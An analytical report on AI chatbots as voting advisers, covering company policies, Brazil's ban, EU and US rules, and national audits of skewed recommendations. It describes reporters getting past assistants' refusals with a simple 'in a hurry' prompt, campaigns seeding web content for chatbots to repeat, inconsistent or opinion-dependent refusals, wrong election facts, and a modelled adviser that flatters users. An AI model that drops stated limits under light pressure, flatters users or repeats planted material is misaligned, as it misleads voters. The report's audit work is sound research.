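In January 2024 OpenAI banned people from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. It said it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and would keep the ban until it knew more. It also prohibited chatbots that impersonate candidates and applications that discourage people from voting.

In a 2026 election statement, OpenAI described a narrower ban, under which campaigns may not use its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They may use ChatGPT for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing, as long as people direct the work. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements. Bernard points out that the statement conflicts with the company's formal usage policy, which still banned any use for political campaigning.

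OpenAI doesn't define "scaled". It presumably allows a single speech and forbids a million personalised emails, but a local candidate who sends 500 letters can't tell whether they are allowed. The British persuasion experiments give some reason to worry more about volume than about personalisation, which added little to a chatbot's effect.

Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and false information about voting procedures, but it allows ordinary campaign work. Its safety tests include writing campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should accept. Under the Opus 5 prompt, however, Claude is supposed to end persuasive political writing with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. A campaign volunteer who uses Claude.ai to write a leaflet may have to delete that ending before printing the leaflet.

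None of these rules on campaign use determines what the same assistant should tell an undecided voter. But they do address the danger of a campaign paying to influence the answer, which a rule on voting advice might miss. OpenAI refuses political advertisements, which keeps parties from buying space beside ChatGPT's reply, though it promised this only for the current election cycle.

### Brazil's ban on recommendations

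Brazil has the clearest legal rule. On 2 March 2026 its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which regulates and runs the country's elections, unanimously approved new campaign rules for that year's general election. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user asks. Their systems also may not express an opinion, state a preference, recommend a vote or favour any side, directly or indirectly.

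The ban covers both endorsements and conditional matches. Justice Nunes Marques, who presented the text to the court, said it was meant to stop algorithms from interfering in how people decide to vote. That reason applies to any recommendation, so accurate matches are banned along with biased ones. Erikson objects that a ban this broad gives up the chance to help voters at their own level of knowledge and interest.

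An assistant may still describe candidates, but the court's wording makes it unclear how. Any list has to put somebody first, and ordering it by poll results could count as prioritising the leaders. Truthfully stating that a candidate has a criminal conviction disadvantages that candidate, and the rule has no explicit exception for facts. Strict enforcement could therefore lead companies to refuse to discuss candidates at all instead of presenting them in a balanced way.

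The rule's effect on voting advice websites is also uncertain. The rule covers AI "or equivalent technology", a term the court's resolution doesn't define. A conventional website with a fixed questionnaire and a published formula may not count as AI, but its purpose is to rank parties.

The resolution also requires internet companies to write compliance plans, with deadlines and measurable indicators, for this and many of its other rules. It leaves the detailed terms to the court's president. Compliance was patchy at first. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported in April that chatbots were still answering questions about which candidate was best. A Brazilian research institute tested them again in May for ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026).

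A global company can't easily follow Brazil's rule with one set of instructions for all users. The November prompt for Claude Opus 5 lets Claude name a matching candidate and makes no exception for Brazil. If Anthropic used that prompt unchanged during a Brazilian campaign, Claude would break the court's rule by naming a candidate, even though the company's instructions allow it.

### The European Union, the Netherlands and the United States

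The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election, or how people vote, as high-risk, but it does not ban voting advice. Systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics, are excluded from the high-risk category.

Whether a system falls into this category depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Companies market general assistants for almost every task and say they want users to reach their own political conclusions. An ordinary assistant therefore probably falls outside the category, even if its answers change votes. It would be much harder to argue that a chatbot built and advertised to recommend parties falls outside it.

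Anthropic's November prompt makes the line less clear. By telling Claude to help people decide how to vote, the company has described voting help as a use it expects and supports. A regulator could argue that this makes voting help part of Claude's intended purpose. Anthropic could reply that helping voters apply their own priorities is different from influencing them, and the Act doesn't define "influencing" precisely enough to settle the argument.

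High-risk status would require the provider to manage risks, document the system, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It would not require the assistant to refuse or to present all sides equally. It isn't obvious what accuracy means for voting advice, because a match can be correct under one formula and wrong under another, as the comparison of StemWijzer and Smartvote showed.

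The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The date in force is in the Act's amended text.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has taken a firmer position on voting advice. Erikson reports that before the October 2025 election it warned voters not to use chatbots for this purpose, because the ones it tested recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. The warning is aimed at voters and does not prescribe how an assistant should answer. The authority based it on the chatbots' poor performance, whereas Brazil's ban would apply even to a chatbot that performed perfectly. The warning does not specify how accurate a chatbot would have to be for the authority to consider it safe to use.

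In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is closest to balanced presentation, with an exception for requests. The order covers only government purchases, so it does not limit what an assistant may tell a voter at home, and it has no specific rule on recommending candidates.

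## Audits of what chatbots recommend

The Dutch Data Protection Authority based its warning to voters on an audit conducted before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. According to Firstpost, the authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with voter profiles based on established Dutch VAAs. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives the number of profiles as 1,500. The authority asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each profile and compared their answers with the results of the VAAs StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

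In its announcement *AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. An even spread over the 15 parties would have given these two about 13% of first places between them.

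Recommendations shouldn't necessarily be spread evenly across parties, because the profiles may have resembled some parties more than others. But the chatbots almost never put four other parties, the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. StemWijzer's formula, Smartvote's formula and a plain sum of distances would all put an exact match first, so naming a different party is a mistake by any of these standards.

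The authority also called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It argued that any AI system that gives such advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Hungary and Denmark

Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, also used exact matches to test chatbots. On 23 and 24 March, its researchers gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini five voter profiles, each copied from one party's positions in Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA. In half the trials they asked whom to vote for, and in the other half they asked for a percentage match with each party. They repeated each combination of profile, chatbot and question ten times, which produced 200 answers.

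Liberties' preliminary report *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) covers two of the profiles, one for the governing party, Fidesz, and one for its main challenger, Tisza. The table shows how the chatbots responded when the researchers asked whom to vote for.

| Chatbot and profile | Named the right party as the closest fit | Mentioned Tisza at all |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
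| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With only ten repetitions, a chatbot that answers correctly 30% of the time could still fail every time. But chance can't plausibly explain why Gemini answered correctly ten times for Fidesz but only once for Tisza.

For half of the Tisza profiles, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match. According to polls, this small party had almost no chance of reaching the 5% of votes it needed to enter parliament, so a Tisza sympathiser who followed this suggestion would probably not have helped elect anyone. ChatGPT's match percentages also varied between answers. For the same Fidesz profile, it put the match with one opposition party at 25–35% in one answer and at 60–70% in another.

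Outdated information probably explains much of this. Tisza rose to prominence only in 2024, and every answer that either chatbot gave to the Tisza profile discussed parties that weren't running. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon's later summary for Liberties, does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

In Denmark, researchers from the universities of Copenhagen and Aarhus tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026. They had the models answer questionnaires written for Danish election candidates. The models' answers placed them in the centre or left of centre, close to the Social Democrats. The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models to recommend a party to each.

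The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that the models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The announcement gives no percentages, so the size of the imbalance is unclear. Still, if the models had simply recommended parties that matched their stated opinions, Liberal Alliance should not have been among the three. Asking a chatbot for its political opinions is therefore a poor way to find out which parties it will recommend to other people.

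### One opinion at a time in Japan

Japan's prime minister called the election of 8 February 2026 only four days before the campaign began, and some parties published their manifestos just days before the vote. Miyazaki and Hall tested five models during the last week of the campaign: GPT-5 Mini, the older GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could search posts on X as well as the web. Each day they gave each model profiles of 1,100 invented voters, who differed in gender, region, type of area and political opinion. They sent 36,300 queries over the week. In each one, they asked the model to search the web, choose one of eleven parties and write its name on the first line.

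Each invented voter had at most one political opinion, a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of twelve issues, which was described in the query as the most important policy for them. On the issues with the largest effects, these opinions changed the chance that a model would recommend a particular party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Gender, the personal characteristic with the largest effect, changed it by 0.5 to 7 points. The models became 50 to 68 points more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) if a voter wanted to amend Japan's pacifist constitution, and 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Communist Party if the voter wanted to keep it unchanged.

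A good conditional match should depend on a voter's opinions, not on gender or address, and in this respect the models did well. But wherever the Communist Party took the left-leaning position, at least one other party did too, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa, another left-wing party. A matching formula using only one issue would therefore have produced a tie, and a neutral adviser could have mentioned all the tied parties or picked one at random. Yet when a voter wanted to ban corporate donations to politicians, the four newer models were between 85 and almost 100 points more likely to choose the Communists.

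Most of the convergence therefore reflects how the models broke ties rather than a misunderstanding of the voter. But some recommendations were plainly wrong. When a voter wanted closer cooperation with China, GPT-5 Mini became 60 points more likely to recommend the Communist Party, and Gemini 42 points. In a newspaper questionnaire, the party was neutral on closer relations with China, while two other parties clearly supported them. When a voter wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini became 72 points more likely to recommend the LDP, which had also given a neutral answer, although three other parties leaned in favour.

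When a voter expressed no opinion, three of the five models recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of answers, and four recommended the Communist Party in fewer than 2%, so the models showed no general preference for the left. Letting Grok search X shifted its recommendations slightly to the left, mostly because the LDP and the Communists each lost about a percentage point and Reiwa gained nearly two.

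### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from real people, selecting the 6,022 respondents to a survey after Germany's 2025 election who said they had voted. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, and how important each issue was to them. They left out personal details such as age, gender and education. The paper describes the advice as based on policy views alone, but it also lists the party each person had voted for among the columns kept for Gemini's files, so Gemini may have seen that too. Gemini received the data in files of 20 respondents and added one party's name to each row, without an explanation.

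The researchers compared Gemini's choices with two others. One was the party that the respondent had actually voted for. The other came from an "expert model", which applied the congruence formula to party positions estimated by political scientists. This gave two measures:

congruence gained = congruence with Gemini's party − congruence with the party voted for

congruence missed = congruence with the best-matching party − congruence with Gemini's party

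Just over half of the respondents would have moved to a party closer to their views on the three issues if they had followed Gemini. Just over a third had already voted for the party Gemini chose, and about 12% would have ended up with a worse match. The average gain was 7.84. That is like being about 1.5 points closer to one's party, on the 1-to-11 scale, on an issue with the highest importance weight of 5.

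People with the least interest in politics would have gained 43% more than those with the most, and people with the least education 32% more than those with the most. Gemini's advice missed about the same amount of congruence at every level of interest and education. These groups stood to gain more because their own votes had been further from their stated views. That is encouraging, since ordinary VAAs mostly attract voters already interested in politics.

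However, this measure counts a vote as a mistake whenever it was cast for some other reason, such as trust in a party's leader. Atkinson and Saproza call the result a proof of concept.

Gemini chose the same party as the expert model for 68% of respondents and a different one for 32%. Whether that is a good score depends on how often reasonable methods disagree with each other. In the Danish *Kandidattest*, changing only the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" gave 21.9% of simulated voters a different top party. By this rough comparison, Gemini disagreed with the expert model somewhat more often than two versions of an ordinary formula disagreed with each other.

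The totals for each party are more worrying. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with about 19% under the expert model and 15% who said they had voted for it. The gap between Gemini and the expert model is about 600 people in the sample, most of whom Gemini should have matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the expert model, and sent most of the rest to the Social Democrats. Its mistakes usually kept people on the same side of the political spectrum, although it also moved a fair number from the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats.

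When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, Gemini gave about 15% of respondents a different recommendation. But the totals for each party were nearly identical, so chance doesn't explain the extra recommendations for the AfD.

Processing people in batches of 20 saved a lot of work, but nobody uses an assistant that way. With one person's views at a time, Gemini might have been more careful, asked a question or mentioned a second party that fitted almost as well. The three issues are also a small part of a party's programme. Adding housing or foreign policy could have shifted people's matches towards or away from the AfD, both in the expert model and in Gemini's answers.

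### Why some parties come up too often

| Election | Parties the chatbots favoured | Parties they neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, October 2025 | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK |
| Japan, February 2026 | Communist Party, for most left-leaning opinions | Sanseito, Team Mirai |
| Denmark, 2026 | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
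| Hungary, 2026 | DK, for voters who agreed with Tisza | Tisza |
| Germany, 2025 (tested afterwards) | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |

In every audit, the chatbots concentrated their recommendations on too few parties. Which parties benefited differed from country to country, so a general bias towards the left or the right can't explain the results in this table.

For Japan, Miyazaki and Hall mainly blame the sources the models could read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' software. Party websites, above all the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers.

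Miyazaki and Hall also asked four of the models to label 30 web pages as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models almost always labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they mislabelled some parties' pages as news, in a few cases nearly every time. *Akahata* is a difficult case because it has a masthead, news articles and signed editorials, and calls itself a newspaper. Voters who see only the chatbot's summary may never learn where the information came from, and without knowing the publisher they can't allow for its bias.

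The researchers' own data suggest that open websites explain only part of the pattern. Both versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, yet Grok was even more likely than GPT-5 Mini to recommend the Communist Party to voters who wanted to keep the constitution. The pattern also persisted when the researchers turned web search off, though it was much weaker in two of the older models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In tests of newer models in March, left-leaning opinions made GPT-5.4 56 points more likely to recommend the Communists with web search and 60 points more likely without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the increases were 43 points with search and 42 without.

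Search therefore seems to matter for some models, while others learned the association in training. Open party websites could have influenced that training too, because companies train models on text from the web, but outsiders can't check this. Either way, when newspapers block AI companies for good commercial reasons, chatbots may depend more on what parties write about themselves.

Bot Mutiny reports that American campaigns and influence operations now write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. It mentions websites that pose as local news while promoting Democratic candidates for the House. A chatbot that can't distinguish a party's page from a newspaper is easy to manipulate this way.

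Atkinson and Saproza offer another explanation for the AfD's high share. The press and academics have written so much about the party that its name probably appears in training data far more often than those of Die Linke or the BSW. This would also fit the neglect of small Dutch parties. But Atkinson and Saproza also cite earlier work by von der Heyde and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5, asked to predict how Germans had voted in 2017, overestimated support for Die Linke. Prominence alone would not easily explain opposite errors about the same party, although the models differ and predicting a vote is a different task from recommending one.

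Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. In an invented example, a voter stands at 9 on an immigration scale where 11 is the most restrictive position, and the experts place the Christian Democrats at 8 and the AfD at 11. The Christian Democrats are the closer match, because they are 1 point away and the AfD is 2. If Gemini places the Christian Democrats at 6, they are 3 points away and the AfD becomes the match.

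A third possibility is that Gemini knows the positions but compares them in another way. In the "directional" theory of voting, people don't look for the nearest party. They look for the one that pushes hardest in the direction they favour:

directional score = (voter's position − midpoint) × (party's position − midpoint)

The midpoint of the scale is 6, so the same voter gives the Christian Democrats 3 × 2 = 6 and the AfD 3 × 5 = 15. A chatbot that reasoned this way would send moderately conservative people to the far right and moderately progressive people to the far left. That resembles the Dutch results and some of the Japanese ones. It doesn't explain why Gemini avoided Die Linke, unless prominence also worked against that party. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and Atkinson and Saproza say they can't identify the cause.

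Outdated information is a simpler problem and probably a common one. In a blog post on the Dutch audit, de León, Votta and colleagues point out that many people consult VAAs only days before an election and may well use chatbots then too. By that time, parties may have merged, changed leaders or published new manifestos. If a model relies on its training data, its answers won't reflect these changes, and a model that searches the web may still find an outdated page.

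The wording of the question also matters. When Liberties asked Gemini for percentages, it gave Tisza a score in 90% of its answers, but when Liberties presented Tisza's programme and asked for advice, Gemini named Tisza as the closest fit in only one of ten attempts. In Japan, chatbots usually recommended a party to voters who mentioned one opinion but often refused when voters mentioned none. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to choose for 66% of the voters who mentioned no opinion and for almost none of the others.

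### Whether refusals hold

Many of the audits asked for recommendations in ways that made it hard for chatbots to refuse. NPR tested something closer to an ordinary conversation before the American midterms, and Bot Mutiny describes the results. Reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI about five New York contests, from governor to state assembly. The reporters posed as a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn who cared about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulation.

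All five assistants at first declined to recommend anyone. The reporters got past most of these refusals by saying they were "in a hurry". After two or three messages, every assistant except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative candidate lists based on their stated preferences, but none of the five gave the independent any names. Grok responded "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for" and then, after a follow-up message, produced what it called a quick list.

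The independent had also stated a priority, the cost of living, but candidates of every party promise to lower it, so it didn't distinguish between them. Views on abortion and guns do separate American candidates, mostly by party. The assistants therefore helped the two voters who could probably have relied on the party labels on the ballot, but not the independent, who couldn't. An independent might have gained more from being asked which remedies for high prices they preferred.

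OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke a particular response and that few voters use ChatGPT this way. The reporters did keep pushing, but telling an assistant that you are in a hurry is not a technical trick. Mia Taylor, who was filling in her own ballot in Los Angeles, also got a recommendation only after an initial refusal.

Anthropic replied that Claude had presented both lists as answers to the criteria in the reporters' messages, and that the company had recently improved Claude's instructions on voting advice. The first point is reasonable, because a list of matches to a voter's stated criteria is not an endorsement. But it doesn't explain why Claude had refused moments earlier instead of asking for the criteria. Microsoft and Meta answered in general terms, and SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not reply.

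Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". The audits suggest that refusing inconsistently may be worse than always refusing, because only users who insist get a recommendation. Refusal rates can also vary with users' opinions. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning views. It refused 38% of voters who wanted to limit foreign workers.

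In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said that they couldn't decide for the user, then in the same answer analysed the parties in a way that favoured some of them. Liberties suggests that such a disclaimer may make the advice more credible because it looks like caution. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test how human readers responded.

Gemini was the strictest assistant in New York, yet in Hungary it had openly recommended Fidesz to the voter who shared that party's views. Google may have changed its rules between March and the autumn, or it may apply stricter ones to American elections. Users can't infer from an audit in one country how an assistant will behave in another.

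An assistant that refuses to recommend a candidate can still get facts wrong. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that a project for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 closely fought American contests by late October. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting procedures were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

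Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been missing because the researchers partly used its interface for developers. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

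### From a recommendation to a vote

A skewed recommendation changes an election only if people act on it. The German results and the British trial of WhoGetsMyVote allow a rough estimate of the effect. It assumes that 10% of voters ask Gemini, that Gemini wrongly recommends the AfD to 10% of them, and that being ranked first wins a party 3.7 extra votes per 100 people, as it did for stated votes in Britain. The AfD would then gain 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.037 of all votes, or about 4 in every 10,000.

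That would rarely matter under proportional representation, although a small party near a threshold could lose its seats as a result. The true effect could be larger if chatbots are more persuasive than a website's ranking, or smaller because many Germans would never vote for the AfD, whatever Gemini advised.

Real people also ask differently from the voters in these audits, who stated their opinions clearly, sometimes as numbers, and in most cases received a single answer. Someone using their own account may hint at the answer they want, and may have a long history of conversations that the assistant can draw on. Atkinson and Saproza expect earlier conversations to influence the advice. An assistant that tends to agree with its users could raise or lower the AfD's share.

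Users may also supply the information themselves. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments, uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum for a local school board election and asked an AI which candidate was closest to his views. The assistant didn't need to find a party's website or recall names from its training, so most of the proposed causes of skewed advice would have had little effect. It could still have misjudged what the candidates said, but Rand could check its answer against the video.

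Only the companies can see how often people ask in this way and how the chatbots answer. Anthropic's September sample contained only about 25 requests for Claude to choose, far too few to show whether it favoured a party.

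## The case for and against each rule of behaviour

Better data could correct many of the faults that auditors have found in chatbots' recommendations, but even a perfectly accurate assistant would need a rule about when to give advice. The case for each of the four rules rests partly on premises that research could test and partly on value judgements.

### Refusal

The main argument for refusal is that voting advice could give one company too much power. Its assistant can advise a great many voters, its errors may all favour the same side, and its recommendations probably change some votes. The audits support the claim about errors, but nobody has measured how a plain recommendation affects real votes. Besides these empirical claims, the argument rests on the value judgement that no private company should have this much influence over an election, even if it uses that influence well. *Decentralising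 LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that commercial chatbots move the power to inform voters from democratic institutions and parties to private companies. Erikson adds that many popular chatbots are American-owned, so the US government could interfere in foreign elections through orders or legislation.

Refusing to give voting advice removes only part of this power, because an assistant that just describes the candidates also influences voters. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* proposes instead that public institutions or civil society groups build or oversee the systems that voters consult, which would still let people get help.

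A second argument is that voting advice threatens voters' independence. Anthropic wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions. But people have long asked spouses, unions and newspapers for advice without giving up their independence. They lose it only if they can't assess the advice or stop trying to, and whether that happens with chatbots is an empirical question. According to the University of Copenhagen, Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish audit, fears that users find it nearly impossible to critically assess what chatbots tell them. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select points that reinforce a user's existing leaning, leaving them more confident but no better informed. Both concerns apply to factual answers as much as to recommendations.

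The third argument is that an assistant needs the trust of people in every party. If it backed one candidate, the other side's supporters might also stop believing what it says about registration deadlines. *Nature*'s experience supports this concern about endorsements, but it offers little evidence about conditional matches, which don't require the assistant to take a side.

But a voter who gets no answer still has to vote. Scott Alexander's *Use AI This Election*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the quick alternatives: following the party line, following newspaper or pressure-group endorsements, or picking the candidate with the funniest name. People with little interest in politics have the worst alternatives, and in the German test they had the most to gain from Gemini's advice.

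Defenders of refusal can reply that advice may help most of the people who follow it and still damage the election. In a hypothetical race between candidates A and B, 100,000 voters know nothing about either. A would suit 60,000 of them better, and B would suit the other 40,000 better.

| What the voters do | Choose the candidate who suits them | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
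| Follow advice that is right 70% of the time for both groups | 70,000 | 54,000 | 46,000 |
| Follow advice that is right 70% of the time, with every error favouring B | 70,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

In the last row, 20,000 more people vote for the candidate who suits them than if everyone had guessed, yet B wins by a landslide even though A suits the electorate better. An assistant's average accuracy therefore can't justify letting it recommend candidates. The direction of its errors also matters, and refusal is a reasonable precaution as long as nobody knows that direction. Refusal becomes harder to defend once auditors can measure the errors and companies correct them.

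### Balanced presentation

Balanced presentation gives uninformed voters a better basis for choosing than a guess and leaves the decision to them. This argument assumes that voters can work out which candidate suits them, which is an empirical claim, and that an assistant can describe the candidates fairly. It also assumes that changing people's minds with accurate information is acceptable. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) defends this last assumption well. An assistant that could never change anyone's mind would have to avoid repeating good arguments, so a shift towards one candidate doesn't by itself prove that the assistant was biased.

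Describing the candidates fairly is harder. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can do it perfectly, because a moderate position between left and right is still a political position and doing nothing favours whoever is already stronger. But neutrality comes in degrees, and they compare eight techniques for approximating it on five qualities: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. The table applies each technique to voting advice.

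| Technique | Example in voting advice | Qualities it lacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Explain what the office does instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Describe every reasonable option | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Give a one-sided answer and label it | Safety, fairness |
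| Uniform neutrality | Treat every user and party alike | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publish the assistant's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer many assistants with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality has the fewest drawbacks, but according to the paper it may not be enough for some requests, such as a request to recommend a candidate. Balanced presentation corresponds to reasonable pluralism, which requires someone to decide which options are reasonable. California's 2026 primary for governor had 61 candidates, so an answer that gave each one 100 words would run to 6,100 words. Covering only the six leaders in the polls makes the answer readable but puts the other 55 at a disadvantage.

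One possible standard is that an assistant should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. This guards against caricature, but candidates will also approve of descriptions that repeat their own advertising.

Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the Japanese audit, makes this his main complaint in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. He asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. It declined to recommend anyone, explained the offices on the ballot, and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall considers this a clear improvement on earlier models. But when a candidate claimed to care about affordability, the model repeated the claim without checking his voting record, his donors' interests or economists' views of his plans. A campaign can exploit this by filling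 the web with appealing promises.

Campaigns already write material for chatbots, but they may not be very good at it yet. Six months before the midterms, NOTUS reported that most operatives in both parties didn't know what chatbots would say about their candidates or how to change it.

But a balanced answer doesn't have to take candidates at their word. Before California's primary, Alexander asked Claude about Measure A, which would extend a property tax of $48 a year per parcel for community colleges around Oakland. Nobody had filed an official argument against it, so a summary of the official arguments would have given only one side. Claude described the colleges' recent history of mismanagement. It also reported that a flooring company with contracts at the colleges was the largest donor to the campaign for the measure, giving $75,000, about half of the total. Claude had to judge whether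 the donation was worth mentioning, but the reader can check that judgement.

### Conditional match

A conditional match spares voters the work of comparing candidates but lets them decide what matters. The case for it depends on two empirical premises, that users can state what they want and that the assistant knows what the candidates would do. It also depends on the value judgment that policy agreement is a good reason to vote for someone.

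Anderson and Fossen's 2014 book chapter *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* shows how much that third premise leaves out. If representatives are delegates who carry out voters' wishes, policy agreement is what matters. If they are trustees whom voters choose for their judgement, competence and principles may matter more. Deliberative democrats, who see politics as a process of solving problems together, expect discussion to change people's preferences, so they see no reason to treat a voter's first answers as final. *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* (2014) traces the matching model to social choice theory, which is about adding up individual preferences. A developer can therefore treat every party fairly and still favour one view of what elections are for.

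A conversation handles some of these problems better than a questionnaire. Democratic Audit asks which issues are supposed to represent what is at stake in an election, and Atkinson and Saproza point out that people talking to an AI can name their own. Users can also ask for an honest or experienced candidate. But many people haven't thought through their priorities, so the assistant has to ask them questions, and its choice of questions again influences which issues count.

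Alexander tried the method on ten races in which he didn't yet know whom he would support. He told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more building and was wary of government overreach, and he named three political writers he admired. Claude recommended the candidate he eventually voted for in five races and his second choice in three. In the other two, he disagreed with Claude but could see its reasons. He estimated that he was about 50% happier with his choices than he would have been without AI.

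This is a case report from one unusually well-informed user. Alexander graded the answers himself and compared Claude's advice with votes he cast after reading it, so if Claude's arguments persuaded him, they also raised its score. He didn't always follow the advice, though. Claude recommended Al Muratsuchi for state superintendent of schools, and Alexander voted for Joshua Newman.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. Alexander votes for candidates with a real chance in important races and follows his conscience in minor ones. He hadn't told Claude this, so it tended to ignore fringe candidates. It treated building as almost his only concern. It also inferred, probably from the word "liberal", that he leaned Democratic, and steered him away from Republicans more than he wanted.

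At the end, he asked Claude to ignore his beliefs and tell him whom it would recommend to a stranger. Claude changed four recommendations, and he liked three of the new ones better, so his stated preferences had made the advice worse in those three races. This shows how badly a short description can represent a person's views, but one man's taste proves too little to be an argument for endorsement.

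Slant is particularly hard to notice when an assistant bases it on the user's inferred politics. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall describes an assistant that reads a user's history, guesses where they stand on a controversial question and gives them the best case for that side. The user thinks they have received an analysis. Hall would prefer a visible menu that lets people read a neutral answer first and then ask for, say, a conservative or a libertarian one. The menu would make the slant explicit but add a step that users may find annoying.

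Hidden weights are a similar problem. Atkinson and Saproza warn that a company could nudge voters towards the "right" parties while claiming to be neutral, because nobody can fully trace how a model reached its recommendation. An assistant could reduce this risk by showing each candidate's position with a source, the weight it gave each issue, and the resulting ranking. The model may have reached its answer in a different way, but users could still check whether the stated reasons support the ranking.

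An assistant that shows its calculation can still flatter the user by skewing the inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an adviser whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels. It tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who don't expect this mistake the tilt for information, and some become more extreme. Users who do expect it can correct for it, but they still learn less because the adviser's answers depend less on the truth.

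Suppose, for example, that an honest assistant praises a good plan 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the user likes a candidate, a flattering assistant praises that candidate's plan 90% of the time when it is good and 60% of the time when it is bad. A user who starts at even odds can be 82% confident that the plan is good after praise from the honest assistant, but only 60% confident after the same praise from the flatterer. A user who knows about the flattery will stop at 60%, but scepticism cannot recover the information an honest answer would have provided.

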